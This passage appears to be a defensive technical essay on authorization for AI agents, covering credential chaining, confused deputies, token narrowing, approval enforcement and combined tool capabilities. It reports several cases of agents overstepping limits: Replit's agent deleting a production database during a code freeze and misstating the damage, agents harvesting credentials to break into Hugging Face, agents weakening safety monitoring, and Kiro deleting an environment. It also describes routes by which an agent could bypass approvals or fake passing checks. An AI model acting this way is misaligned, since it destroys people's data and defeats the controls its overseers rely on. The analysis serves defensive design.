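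The role's permissions replace the caller's for those requests. But the program still has its `ci-test` credentials and can switch between them and the role's, so it can use both sets of permissions. The caller can add a session policy, which limits the session to what both the role and the policy allow, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

A program can reach one role through another. Suppose that only `artifact-sync`, a role that copies finished builds between storage areas, can assume `build-publisher`, and that the pipeline's role, `ci-test`, can assume `artifact-sync`. The pipeline can then reach `build-publisher` by assuming `artifact-sync` first, but an administrator who reads the trust policy for `build-publisher` will find no mention of the pipeline. AWS limits a session obtained through another role to one hour, but the program can repeat the chain when the session expires.

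AWS can also attach a label called the source identity to the first session, but only if someone has set this up. Later sessions in the chain keep the label and cannot change it, and trust policies can test for it, which makes it more useful than the earlier actors in an RFC 8693 token.

A program can gain a role's powers without assuming the role. On AWS, whoever starts a new workload, such as a function or a virtual machine, can attach a role to it if they have a separate permission, `iam:PassRole`. The workload then receives temporary credentials for that role. Suppose the release assistant may create functions, choose their code, run them and attach `build-publisher` to them. Even if the trust policy of `build-publisher` admits only AWS's function service, the assistant could write a function that uploads a package, attach the role and run it, which in practice gives the assistant the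 role's powers.

This equivalence holds only if the assistant controls the code. If it could attach the role only to functions someone else had written, it could use the role only to do what those functions do. Administrators can also restrict `iam:PassRole` to particular roles and kinds of workload.

In 2026 the security company BeyondTrust showed how an outsider could gain access to a role attached to a workload. The workload was the Code Interpreter in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. The Code Interpreter is a sandbox where an agent can run code. As Smith reports in *A Package Name Was All It Took* (2026), Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust found that someone who could choose the name of a software package to install could run commands in the sandbox. If the customer had attached a role to the sandbox, those commands could also fetch the role's temporary credentials,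 allowing that person to do anything the role permitted.

An ordinary bug gave access to the sandbox. AWS fixed it in April, Garcia bypassed the fix, and AWS fixed it again in July. AWS's bulletin on the second flaw, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), assumes an attacker who is already authenticated.

However, customers attach a role intentionally so that code in the sandbox can use it, and the agent writes much of that code. AWS says AgentCore authorizes requests based on the credentials provided, and the role's credentials are valid regardless of what caused the agent to use them. If a prompt injection got the agent to write code an attacker wanted, that code could therefore still use the role after both fixes.

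In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used harvested credentials to move between systems. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that The Hacker News summarizes in *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026).

### When the caller's identity drops out

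In many business tools, a hop happens without anyone requesting a credential because someone stored one in advance. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets an employee, called the maker, build an agent for colleagues. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes how a maker can connect an agent to another system, such as the document store SharePoint, with the maker's own credentials. A colleague then needs permission to use the agent, but not to use SharePoint. The agent signs in as the maker, so SharePoint applies the maker's permissions. If the maker can open confidential contracts and the colleague cannot, the agent may open them for the colleague. The agent is then a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, except that the rights it misuses belong to a person.

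Other settings can widen this gap. A maker can publish an agent that requires no login, so that anyone with the link can make it send requests to SharePoint under the maker's name. A co-author with permission to edit the agent can rewrite its instructions while it continues to use the maker's credentials, and so direct what it does with the maker's access. Shamir notes that different teams may review the public access and the stored credentials, and that each setting can look acceptable on its own.

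In Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automated workflows, an agent can start a workflow, or flow, that runs with connections stored by the flow's author. That flow may start a child flow with its own stored connections. When the child flow changes a record, the change may be allowed without regard to who made the original request.

In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, a company can create identities for its agents from a template called a blueprint. Each agent identity can have its own roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Shamir cites research showing that an attacker who compromised a blueprint could authenticate as the identities that belong to it. If a blueprint has twenty agents, and nineteen can only read calendars but one can delete databases, the company has to guard the blueprint as carefully as it guards the agent that can delete databases.

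Shamir heads research and development at SpecterOps, which sells BloodHound, software that maps such links, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. He explains what the settings allow but gives no figures on how many companies use them this way. He also reports that Microsoft has added controls to restrict makers' credentials and anonymous access.

### Authority as an intersection

A natural remedy is to let a request do only what every party in its chain may do. The chain's authority is then the intersection of the parties' permissions. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, build a formal system around this rule. When agent *i* calls agent *j*, the call gets only the tools that both of them have:

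T(i→j) = Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ

A longer chain gets only the tools that all its members have. The table below shows a possible result for a request that goes from Dana through the assistant to the pipeline. The pipeline's column includes what it can obtain as `build-publisher`.

| Permission | Dana | Assistant | Pipeline | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
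| Edit the main branch | Yes | No | No | No |
| Edit other branches | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read tickets | No | Yes | No | No |
| Upload packages | No | No | Yes | No |

Under the rule, the chain may read code and run tests, but it may not upload packages, because neither Dana nor the assistant is allowed to. Adding another party can never give the chain more permissions, and the order of the parties makes no difference. Tripathi and colleagues also prove that the rule is no stricter than necessary, since it keeps every permission that all the parties share.

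They treat other limits similarly. If any party needs human approval for an action, the whole chain needs it. Budgets require an extra rule, because capping each call at what the caller has left works only if the caller makes one call at a time. An agent with $100 left could call three others at once and let each spend $100. The amounts it sets aside for them, plus what it keeps for itself, must therefore total no more than $100.

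The intersection rule can block legitimate work. In the table, it denies the chain access to support tickets because Dana can't access them, although the company gave the assistant that access so that it could help engineers. The rule would also have kept Hardy's compiler from recording its statistics, because the customers had no right to write to the statistics file. A scheduled job may have no user whose rights could be included in the intersection.

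The guarantee also depends on accurate information about tools, data and permissions. Tripathi and colleagues separate two sources of error:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(wrong facts) + P(unsafe action allowed | correct facts)

Their algebra addresses only the last term, but the first is the bigger concern for the release assistant. At this company, the harmless-sounding permission to "run tests" allows the assistant to run whatever commands the branch contains. The intersection keeps that permission, so it prevents the upload only if those commands also run with the chain's reduced rights.

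Tripathi and colleagues report that their full system intervened in 94.8% of policy-violating events on their own workload, while agents completed 86.9% of tasks. An intervention could be a request for approval rather than a refusal. The 94.8% figure covers many checks together, so it does not show how much the intersection rule contributed.

### Tokens that can only be narrowed

To apply the rule, each party needs a way to pass on less than it has. Macaroons, a type of token introduced in 2014, let any holder add restrictions but not remove them. They rely on a keyed hash, a function H that turns a secret key and a message into a short code from which nobody can feasibly work out the key. The ticket service creates a token with an identifier, *id*, and a signature,

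s₀ = H(k, id),

where *k* is a secret that only the ticket service has. Before passing the token to `notes-writer`, the assistant's software adds a restriction, *r*, such as "tickets from customer 4471 only", and replaces the signature with

s₁ = H(s₀, r).

`notes-writer` receives *id*, *r* and s₁. The ticket service can recompute s₁ from *k* to confirm that nobody has altered the restriction. `notes-writer` can add another restriction by using s₁ as the next key, but it cannot remove the existing one, because that would require s₀, which it cannot calculate from s₁. These steps do not require a call to the issuer, but nothing forces the assistant's software to add a restriction.

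With transaction tokens, a central service issues every token and enforces limits on its scope. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token that lasts minutes at most and accompanies a single request through a company's internal services. The token identifies whom the request is for and can also fix details that no service along the way may alter, such as an order to buy 100 shares of a particular stock. A service may obtain a replacement with a narrower scope, but never a wider one. If the central service cannot determine the scope of a token it receives, it must refuse to issue a new one. By August 2026 the draft had the consensus of its working group but was not yet a standard.

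*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual proposal at an earlier stage, adds information about agents to the token. The token identifies the agent that started the chain and the latest agent, and carries a count that starts at one and rises each time another agent takes over. Raut intends services to use this information in access decisions, whereas RFC 8693 rules out using information about earlier actors that way. For example, a ticket service could refuse any request that began with an outside company's agent, however many internal agents had handled it since. The token can also record the lowest trust rating of any agent in the chain. If an outside assistant rated "low" passes a request to an internal billing agent rated "high", the request stays "low". These fields don't list the agents between the first and the latest, so an investigator would have to look for them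 in the issuer's log.

Raut also requires that the model never handle tokens. The software around the model must exchange tokens and keep them out of the text the model reads, and nothing the model writes may bypass or manipulate the process. Read strictly, that last condition would rule out the invented company's pipeline, because the commands the assistant writes into a branch can make `ci-test` exchange a token, even though the assistant has no tool for doing so itself.

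The scheme depends on agents requesting a replacement token before each further call. If an agent passes on the token it received, the token keeps the old information and its count of agents is only a minimum. Transaction tokens are also valid only within one trust domain (a group of systems under a common set of security rules), so a call to an outside service needs another mechanism.

### When a service swaps in its own credentials

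Narrowing a token has no effect once a service stops using that token. The invented company could adopt all of these measures for its internal requests and still let the assistant publish:

1. Dana's request reaches the assistant with a token for reading code, editing branches and running tests.
2. The assistant's software obtains a narrower token, good only for running tests, and sends it to the pipeline.
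3. The pipeline confirms that the token permits a test run and starts one.
4. The test run uses the pipeline's own `ci-test` token, as it always has, and exchanges it for a `build-publisher` token.
5. The registry confirms that `build-publisher` may upload, and accepts the package.

The narrowing worked, and each check returned the correct result for what it covered. But the narrowed token controlled only whether a test run could start, and the pipeline's own credentials controlled everything after that. Similarly, when a Copilot Studio agent uses its maker's credentials, the user's identity determines whether they may use the agent, but the maker's identity determines which documents the agent can open.

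Transaction tokens also make such a swap possible. A scheduled job has no incoming token, so Tulshibagwale and colleagues let a service start a new transaction and state who its subject is, even in an unsigned object. The issuer must authenticate the service and decide whether it may have the token, but the draft leaves the policy for that decision to each company. Under a lax policy, a service that had received a narrowed token could set it aside and request a new one this way. The new token would have a new transaction identifier and would not have to include any record of the earlier chain.

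To close the gap, the registry has to check the original request as well as the identity of its immediate caller. The draft makes this possible by requiring each service to pass along the transaction token it received when it calls other services. The registry could then accept an upload only if `build-publisher` may upload and the transaction token covers an upload. Dana's token covers only running tests, so the registry would reject the upload. The registry would also have to refuse uploads without a transaction token, since the test run could otherwise leave it out. If the company cannot change the registry, it can move the right to exchange tokens from `ci-test` to a separate release job whose commands the assistant cannot edit.

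A service that needs rights its callers lack can use its own credentials for the steps its programmers fixed in advance, and the caller's credentials for anything the caller chose. Hardy's compiler could have written its statistics under its own license and opened the debugging file with the customer's rights. An agent's actions are harder to divide this way, because it may be unclear whether a call was the user's choice or came from something else the agent had read.

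## Approvals that do not stop the action

Companies often let an agent take a risky step on the condition that somebody approves it first. That condition blocks an execution path only if the system that holds the resource would refuse the action without the approval, which makes it an enforced approval. If the action would go through anyway, it is an approval by convention, however firmly the company tells people to obtain it. The release manager's sign-off in the invented company's handbook is an approval by convention, because the package registry accepts uploads without it.

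An administrator can run this refusal test on a copy of the system by sending the request without the approval and seeing whether it succeeds. The request must use the same credentials the agent would use. On GitHub, for example, a protected branch can refuse any change that lacks the required approvals, but according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, these rules do not apply to administrators by default. GitHub would therefore refuse a test change from an ordinary developer's account, but an agent running with an administrator's token could still make the change.

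### An instruction to ask first

The simplest approval by convention is an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "ask before changing the production database". This makes the agent more likely to request approval, but the database receives the same query with the same credential whether or not the agent does so. The agent may skip this step because of a prompt injection or because it misjudges whether the instruction applies.

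Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* that AWS and the security training organization SANS regard prompt instructions as suggestions. They recommend default-deny instead, which means a system refuses everything that isn't explicitly allowed. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that a restriction isn't a boundary if you can talk your way past it.

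In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose software builds and runs applications, violated such an instruction. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building an application with it and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that this happened "during a code freeze and shutdown". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduces, writing that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible."

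The freeze evidently existed only as an instruction, since the agent could still access the database. In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. That changes the result of the refusal test, provided that an agent working in development has no credential for production. Fortune (2025) also lists better tools for restoring data and a mode in which the agent only plans. A company can enforce a freeze itself by withdrawing the agent's write permission until the freeze ends.

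Agents can also interpret text as permission when no one meant to give it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### A confirmation box in front of a working credential

Many agent applications show the user each proposed call and wait for a click. This is stronger than an instruction in the prompt because the host program enforces the wait and the model cannot skip it. However, the service that receives the call usually receives no information about the click. It will accept the same request if the user has turned off the confirmation dialogs, if a rule approves the command automatically, or if the agent writes a script that uses the stored credential directly.

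The Model Context Protocol leaves the box to whoever makes the application. The July 2026 version of its specification recommends some of the relevant duties (SHOULD) and requires others (MUST):

| Duty | Who has it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a person in the loop who can deny tool calls | Application | SHOULD |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | SHOULD |
| Show the user a call's inputs before sending it | Client | SHOULD |
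| Validate inputs and control access | Server | MUST |
| Distrust tool annotations unless they come from a trusted server | Client | MUST |

An application can meet every requirement in the table without ever asking anyone for approval. Model Context Protocol also lets a server request confirmation itself, by answering a call with a request for more input and holding the action until the client retries with the answer. But the client supplies that answer, so the server cannot tell from it whether a person clicked "accept" or the client's software filled it in.

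Tool annotations make the box less dependable still. These are optional labels that a server attaches to its tools, and clients can use them to decide when to ask for confirmation. There are four behavioral labels:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding
- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same arguments is safe
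- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside parties, so its output may contain untrusted content

By default, a client should assume that an unlabeled tool can modify data, destroy it, and interact with external entities. In a project blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that many servers ship without labels, that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, and that a tool labeled read-only can still delete the user's files. A client that skips the approval prompt for read-only tools in effect lets the tool's author decide whether the user sees the call.

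The specification requires clients to distrust unknown servers for this reason, but according to the same post, most clients trust a server once it is installed. When Model Context Protocol published the post in March 2026, no client showed users the labels in its approval prompts. The project advises using labels to inform decisions and relying on network controls or sandboxes for guarantees.

An AWS outage in December 2025 involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which asks for confirmation by default. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper said the outage lasted 13 hours.

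Amazon denies that AI caused the event. It says the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon also says that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage is false.

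A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" unless users configure it otherwise. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Neither statement shows whether someone approved a request from Kiro or had told it to proceed without asking.

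The two accounts of the cause are more compatible than Amazon's tone suggests. An agent may have chosen the deletion, as the newspaper reported, and a role with too many rights allowed it. Amazon is right that such a role is dangerous no matter who uses it, which is also why a confirmation box in Kiro could not make up for the excess rights. Amazon has since added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. If nobody can get that access without the review, this is an enforced approval, though it covers the access and not each action taken with it.

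### Reviewers whom the requester controls

A system that blocks every unapproved action still gives little protection if the requester can supply the approval. Accountants addressed this problem long before computers by dividing each transaction among several people. David Clark and David Wilson brought the practice into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses needed different controls from military systems, which were mainly built to keep secrets, because businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error.

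One of those controls is separation of duty, which means no single person can carry out every part of a sensitive operation. In a purchase, for example, one employee authorizes the order, another records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorizes payment. An employee who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never existed. With the steps divided, the fraud requires several people to collude, and Clark and Wilson accept that the rule does not prevent collusion.

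In their model, the computer enforces the division. It keeps a list of triples,

(user, program, data),

and lets a user run a program on some data only if that triple is on the list. Somebody has to certify that the list really separates the duties, because a computer that checks triples will just as faithfully enforce a list that gives one clerk all four steps. Whoever has the authority to certify a program may not also run it.

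Agents make this scheme less reliable because it is meant to divide work between people, while most systems compare accounts. Suppose an engineer's agent has its own account. The agent proposes a code change, the engineer approves it, and the system records an author and a reviewer with different names. But the engineer asked for the change and may have dictated it. The division also fails when an agent holds both its own token and the engineer's, because it can then approve its own work under the engineer's name.

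GitHub has a rule against the first arrangement for its coding agent, Copilot. Copilot submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before merging it into the code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the repository requires approvals, approval from the person Copilot did the work for does not count toward the required number, so someone else has to approve. The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals, and a company that runs another maker's agent under an ordinary account may have to set up the same exclusion itself.

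The other reviewer no longer has to be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a preview that lets administrators count Copilot's review as a required approval. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files, such as documentation. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's coding agent. GitHub did not say in either announcement whether Copilot's approval can count toward a pull request from that agent. If it can, a repository that requires one approval could accept a change that no person has read. Text planted in the code might also mislead both the coding agent and the reviewer.

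Automated checks have a similar gap. A protected branch can require certain tests to pass before anyone merges a change. By default, any person or program with write access to the repository can set the result of any check, so an agent with that access could mark its own change as passing. An administrator can prevent this by accepting each check's result only from a specific application. A skipped check also satisfies the requirement, so an agent that can get a test skipped may not need to fake its result.

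### Approval of a summary

People often approve a description of an action before the agent has decided exactly what it will do. Suppose an agent asks an engineer, "May I remove the inactive accounts?" The engineer thinks of the about forty accounts that former staff left behind and agrees. The agent then writes a query that counts an account as inactive after thirty days without a login. It runs this query, which the engineer never approved, and deletes 9,000 accounts.

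The agent usually writes the description too, and it may be wrong about the consequences. After deleting Lemkin's database, Replit's agent told him that he could not restore it, but he tried and succeeded. The agent had overstated the damage. If an agent instead wrongly described a deletion as reversible when requesting approval, a careful approver would accept a permanent loss without knowing it.

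An exact description can also go out of date. On GitHub, reviewers approve a diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. The author can push more commits after the approval, and the approval still counts unless an administrator has turned on one of two optional settings. An agent could get approval for a one-line fix and then push a change to the login code before the merge.

One of the settings cancels approvals whenever the diff changes from what the reviewer saw. The other keeps them but requires someone other than the person who pushed the latest changes to approve those changes. GitHub describes the second setting as a compromise for complicated pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends the first for teams worried that someone might add unapproved content to an approved change. Both settings also cancel an approval when the code that the change builds on is modified in certain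 ways after the review. This is sensible because the same lines can have a different effect in a different program.

### A guarded route beside an open one

An approval can pass the refusal test on one route to a resource and be missing from another. For example, a company might require two people to approve any deletion made in its database's administration console, but also give its agent a password for connecting to the database directly. The console refuses an unapproved deletion, but the database carries out the same deletion immediately if the agent sends the command over the direct connection. Whoever tests the approval has to try every route the agent can reach, including those that use other identities.

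Pull requests also have a route around approval. Required approvals keep unreviewed code out of the protected branch, but GitHub Actions, which runs tests and other automated workflows, can run that code before anyone approves it. Depending on the configuration, a workflow may have access to tokens and secrets, which the unapproved code could then use without ever reaching the protected branch. The release assistant similarly publishes through the test pipeline without touching the main one.

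By default, when Copilot pushes changes, GitHub doesn't run workflows until a person clicks a button, as with outside contributors to open-source projects. GitHub advises that person to look especially closely at any change to the files that define the workflows. However, the wait also delays the test results that Copilot needs to correct its work. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators remove the wait. Workflows then run without approval, but the required approvals still apply to the merge, and a repository's owner could easily assume that they cover everything Copilot's code can do.

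### Binding an approval to one action

To enforce an approval, the system that holds the resource has to receive it with the request and check that the two belong together. Suppose a company's cleanup agent, working for an engineer called Priya, wants to delete 412 closed accounts from the customer database. Her colleague Marcus reviews the list and approves it. An approval service then signs a record,

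A = (h(r), requester, approver, expiry, n),

where *r* is the complete request, h(*r*) is a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes), and *n* is a number that the service never uses twice. The agent sends the record along with its request. The database carries out the deletion only if all of these hold:

- The signature is valid.
- The hash of the request it has just received equals h(*r*).
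- The identity making the request is the requester named in the record.
- The approver is entitled to approve, and is neither the requester nor the person for whom the requester is working.
- The expiry time has not passed.
- Nobody has used *n* before.

If the agent adds a 413th account, the hashes differ and the database rejects the request. Another agent cannot use a copy of the record, because the record names a different requester. If Marcus approves at 14:00 with a fifteen-minute limit, the agent cannot use the approval after 14:15. The single-use number matters most for payments, where a program that gets no reply may send the same request again.

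The request has to determine exactly what the action will change, and the command's wording alone may not do that. A command to "delete all closed accounts" has the same hash tomorrow as today, even if sixty more customers close their accounts overnight. The company can avoid this problem by listing the 412 account numbers in the request, or by tying the approval to a particular version of the data, as GitHub ties an approval to a particular diff.

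Silverlock proposes a similar rule for the software around an agent. The software should assemble the whole request, including the operation, the resource, the recipient and any arguments that affect its scope. It should then freeze the request, have a policy engine authorize it, and execute exactly what the engine authorized. Existing standards cover only part of this. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, makes a stolen token useless by requiring each request to carry a proof made with a secret key. As Silverlock points out, the proof covers the request's method and address but not its body. The same proof would therefore match two deletion requests sent to the same address with different lists of accounts in the body.

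Silverlock proposes placing the check in the agent's software and on its network connection, and notes that this works only if the agent's actions and traffic cannot bypass both. A check at the database covers every route to the data. If a company cannot change the database, it can put a small service in front of it that verifies approvals, and make that service the only identity with the right to delete. The refusal test must then confirm that the service refuses requests without an approval and that the database refuses deletions from every other identity.

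None of this helps if the agent can reach the approval service's signing key or add a name to the list of approvers. Under Clark and Wilson's rule, whoever maintains that list should not be able to make the requests it governs. Even with a valid signature, the database can verify only that Marcus's account approved the deletion of 412 accounts, not that Marcus read the list of those accounts.

### More requests than anyone can read

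The obvious objection to any approval system is that agents ask for too many approvals. BeyondTrust, a security company, collected data from coding agents on some early customers' computers (Lagonsin, 2026, *BeyondTrust launches AI agent security on Pathfinder*). Over four weeks, about 132,000 user prompts led to about 1.28 million requested shell commands, or 9.7 per prompt. At that rate, an engineer who gives an agent forty prompts in a day would face 388 commands, which would take 65 minutes to read at ten seconds each.

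A vendor published these figures to launch a product that controls what agents may do, and its sample of early customers may not resemble companies in general. The figures count commands that agents asked to run, and Trent (2026) notes in *One Prompt, Ten Commands* that these did not necessarily run. The count does not show how many commands led to a request for approval, but it does show how much a person would have to read if asked to approve every command.

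BeyondTrust's data also suggest that people have approved some things without noticing. About half of the agents' installed skills came inside code repositories, so an engineer who downloaded a project may also have acquired its skills. Of the coding-agent users BeyondTrust observed, 85% used at least one MCP server, and those users had an average of 4.35 servers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of approval prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. So Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

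Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, a classifier that reviews each call in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals also give the overlap between the two:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both together would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone, and 110 would still have got through.

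Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product. The testers were also working in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences, and developers may take more care with their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and 13.6% is so low that even a large upward correction would leave most of the dangerous commands approved.

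Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A production-level harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because a model graded the harm and because people who choose different modes may be doing different work.

Users respond to frequent approval prompts by turning some or all of them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

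Auto mode filters actions better than a tired user does, but it also fails the refusal test. It runs in the agent's software, and if a user switches to another mode, the database or cloud account still accepts whatever the credential allows. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Silverlock concludes that approvals should be exceptional, since asking a person about every step leads to reflexive clicking. Two of Anthropic's figures are relevant to whether people would pay more attention if they had fewer approvals to read. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They clearly read some of what they are asked to approve, although they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in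 a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

That decline supports the case for asking less often, but the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. A company that only reduces the number of prompts should not expect people to catch most of the dangerous commands.

With an enforced approval, the action does not happen if nobody responds, the request can go to a colleague who is not in the middle of the task, and that colleague sees the exact accounts or files affected. People would probably judge such requests better, but Anthropic's study did not test them. Enforced approvals are practical only if there are few of them. The engineer's agent could run most of its 388 commands in a sandbox without asking anybody, and if three of them would delete live data or publish something, a colleague has time to read all three.

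## Why tools that are safe one by one can be unsafe together

Companies often review an agent's tools one at a time and accept each one that looks harmless. This would be enough if every collection of harmless tools were harmless too. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that it need not be. The proof takes a few lines once these terms are in place:

- An ability is anything an agent can do or bring about.
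- A combination rule, such as {a, b} → c, means that an agent with all the abilities on the left also gains the one on the right.
- The closure of a set of abilities A, or cl(A) for short, is everything the agent has after applying every rule until nothing new appears.
- The forbidden set, F, contains the abilities the agent must never have.
- A set A is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden, so that cl(A) ∩ F = ∅.

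The release assistant's path to publishing starts with a combination rule:

{edit a branch, start the pipeline} → run chosen commands

### The smallest failure

Suppose there are only three abilities, a, b and f, that f is forbidden, and that the only rule is {a, b} → f.

- An agent with only a cannot use the rule, so cl({a}) = {a}, which is safe.
- An agent with only b cannot use it either, so cl({b}) = {b}, which is also safe.
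- An agent with both can use it, so cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}, which is unsafe.

The theorem proves only that two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one. This also applies when two agents pool their abilities, one having a and the other b.

The failure comes from the word "and". If every rule had a single condition, such as a → c, anyone could trace each ability in the closure of a combined set back along a chain of rules to one starting ability. That starting ability would belong to A or to B, so

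cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B).

If neither closure on the right contained anything forbidden, the one on the left would not either, so reviewing tools one at a time would work. But rules with several conditions are common. Spera found such dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, though this figure doesn't measure how often tools are dangerous together.

Spera's conclusion that better component design cannot fix the problem goes too far, because the rules depend on how the components work. For example, giving the pipeline a fixed set of commands would remove the rule about branches. A company can also check the closure of the whole set whenever it adds a tool, which takes little computation.

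### Working out a closure

Take an office agent that can read the office manager's email, request a password reset on the company's payments site, and submit invoices there. The site emails reset links to the manager, who can add new payees, and it automatically pays invoices from any listed payee. The company wants to make sure that the agent can never pay an account of its own choice. There are six abilities and three rules:

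- {read email, request reset} → log in as the manager
- {log in as the manager} → add a payee
- {add a payee, submit invoices} → pay any account

Spera's algorithm keeps a list of abilities to process and, for each rule, a count of the conditions not yet met. It takes an ability from the list and lowers the count of every rule that requires it. When a rule's count reaches zero, the algorithm checks whether the agent already has that rule's result. If not, the agent gains the result and the algorithm adds it to the list.

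| Ability processed | Missing for "log in" | Missing for "add a payee" | Missing for "pay any account" | Ability gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 1 | 2 | |
| Read email | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Request reset | 0 | 1 | 2 | Log in as the manager |
| Submit invoices | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Log in as the manager | 0 | 0 | 1 | Add a payee |
| Add a payee | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pay any account |
| Pay any account | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

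The closure contains all six abilities, including the forbidden one, so the agent's three tools are unsafe together.

The algorithm processes each ability at most once and lowers each rule's count at most once per condition. With *n* abilities, *m* rules and at most *k* conditions per rule, the running time is proportional to *n* + *mk*. A system with 1,000 abilities and 10,000 rules of up to three conditions needs about 31,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Writing down the rules takes much longer, because somebody has to know that the site sends its reset links to that inbox.

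Any two of the office agent's three tools are safe together, so a reviewer who checked every pair would also miss the problem. No single tool is the cause, because adding any one of them to the other two would complete the path.

### Listing every unsafe combination

Removing abilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe, because the agent can then apply only the same rules or fewer. Every unsafe set therefore contains a minimal unsafe set, which becomes safe if any one ability is removed. A company with a complete list of these minimal sets could check a proposed set of tools by looking for a listed set inside it.

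Testing whether a set with *s* members belongs on the list is fast, because it takes only *s* + 1 closures. For the office agent's three tools, one closure checks that they are unsafe together, and three more check that removing any one of them makes the set safe. Spera claims that this test is coNP-complete, which would place it among problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Since the test is fast, the claim can be true only if P = NP, in which case all those problems would have fast methods.

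The list of minimal unsafe sets can be too long for any method to print quickly. Suppose a theft has 30 stages, and either of two tools is enough for each stage. Any set with exactly one tool for each stage is then a minimal unsafe set. There are 2³⁰ of these, more than a billion, although the system has only 60 tools and 61 rules.

A company whose tools are unsafe together can quickly find one minimal unsafe set by removing abilities one at a time and putting back any whose removal makes the rest safe. This takes one closure computation per ability and gives engineers a specific combination to break up. Other unsafe combinations may remain, so the engineers have to compute the closure again after each repair.

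Another of Spera's theorems, that the closure grows by diminishing amounts as an agent gains abilities, fails on the paper's own three-ability example. Adding b to an agent with no abilities enlarges the closure by one, but adding b to an agent that already has a enlarges it by two, because the agent also gains f. A company that believed the theorem might worry less about adding a twentieth tool than about adding a second.

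### How much of this is new

Spera says that the effect is not new. Logicians knew it from Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if p and q, then r", and security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. Bond and Anderson computed a closure in 2001 when they searched for attacks on bank security modules. Spera, whose paper mentions a provisional patent on the method, claims novelty only for the exact treatment of combined abilities in AI agents.

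Spera also says that the failure cannot occur in a "pairwise graph", a diagram in which each arrow leads from one ability to another, but this is true only if every point in the diagram must be a real ability. If engineers add a point for "a and b" that is reached only when both a and b are reached, the diagram can represent the rule {a, b} → f. Spera concedes this but sets such points aside as artificial. Attack graphs, which security engineers use to map how control of one thing gives control of another, have long included such points.

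Spera's *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), a companion paper, proves that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from a database with if-then rules. The branch rule becomes

has(edit) ∧ has(start) ⇒ has(run),

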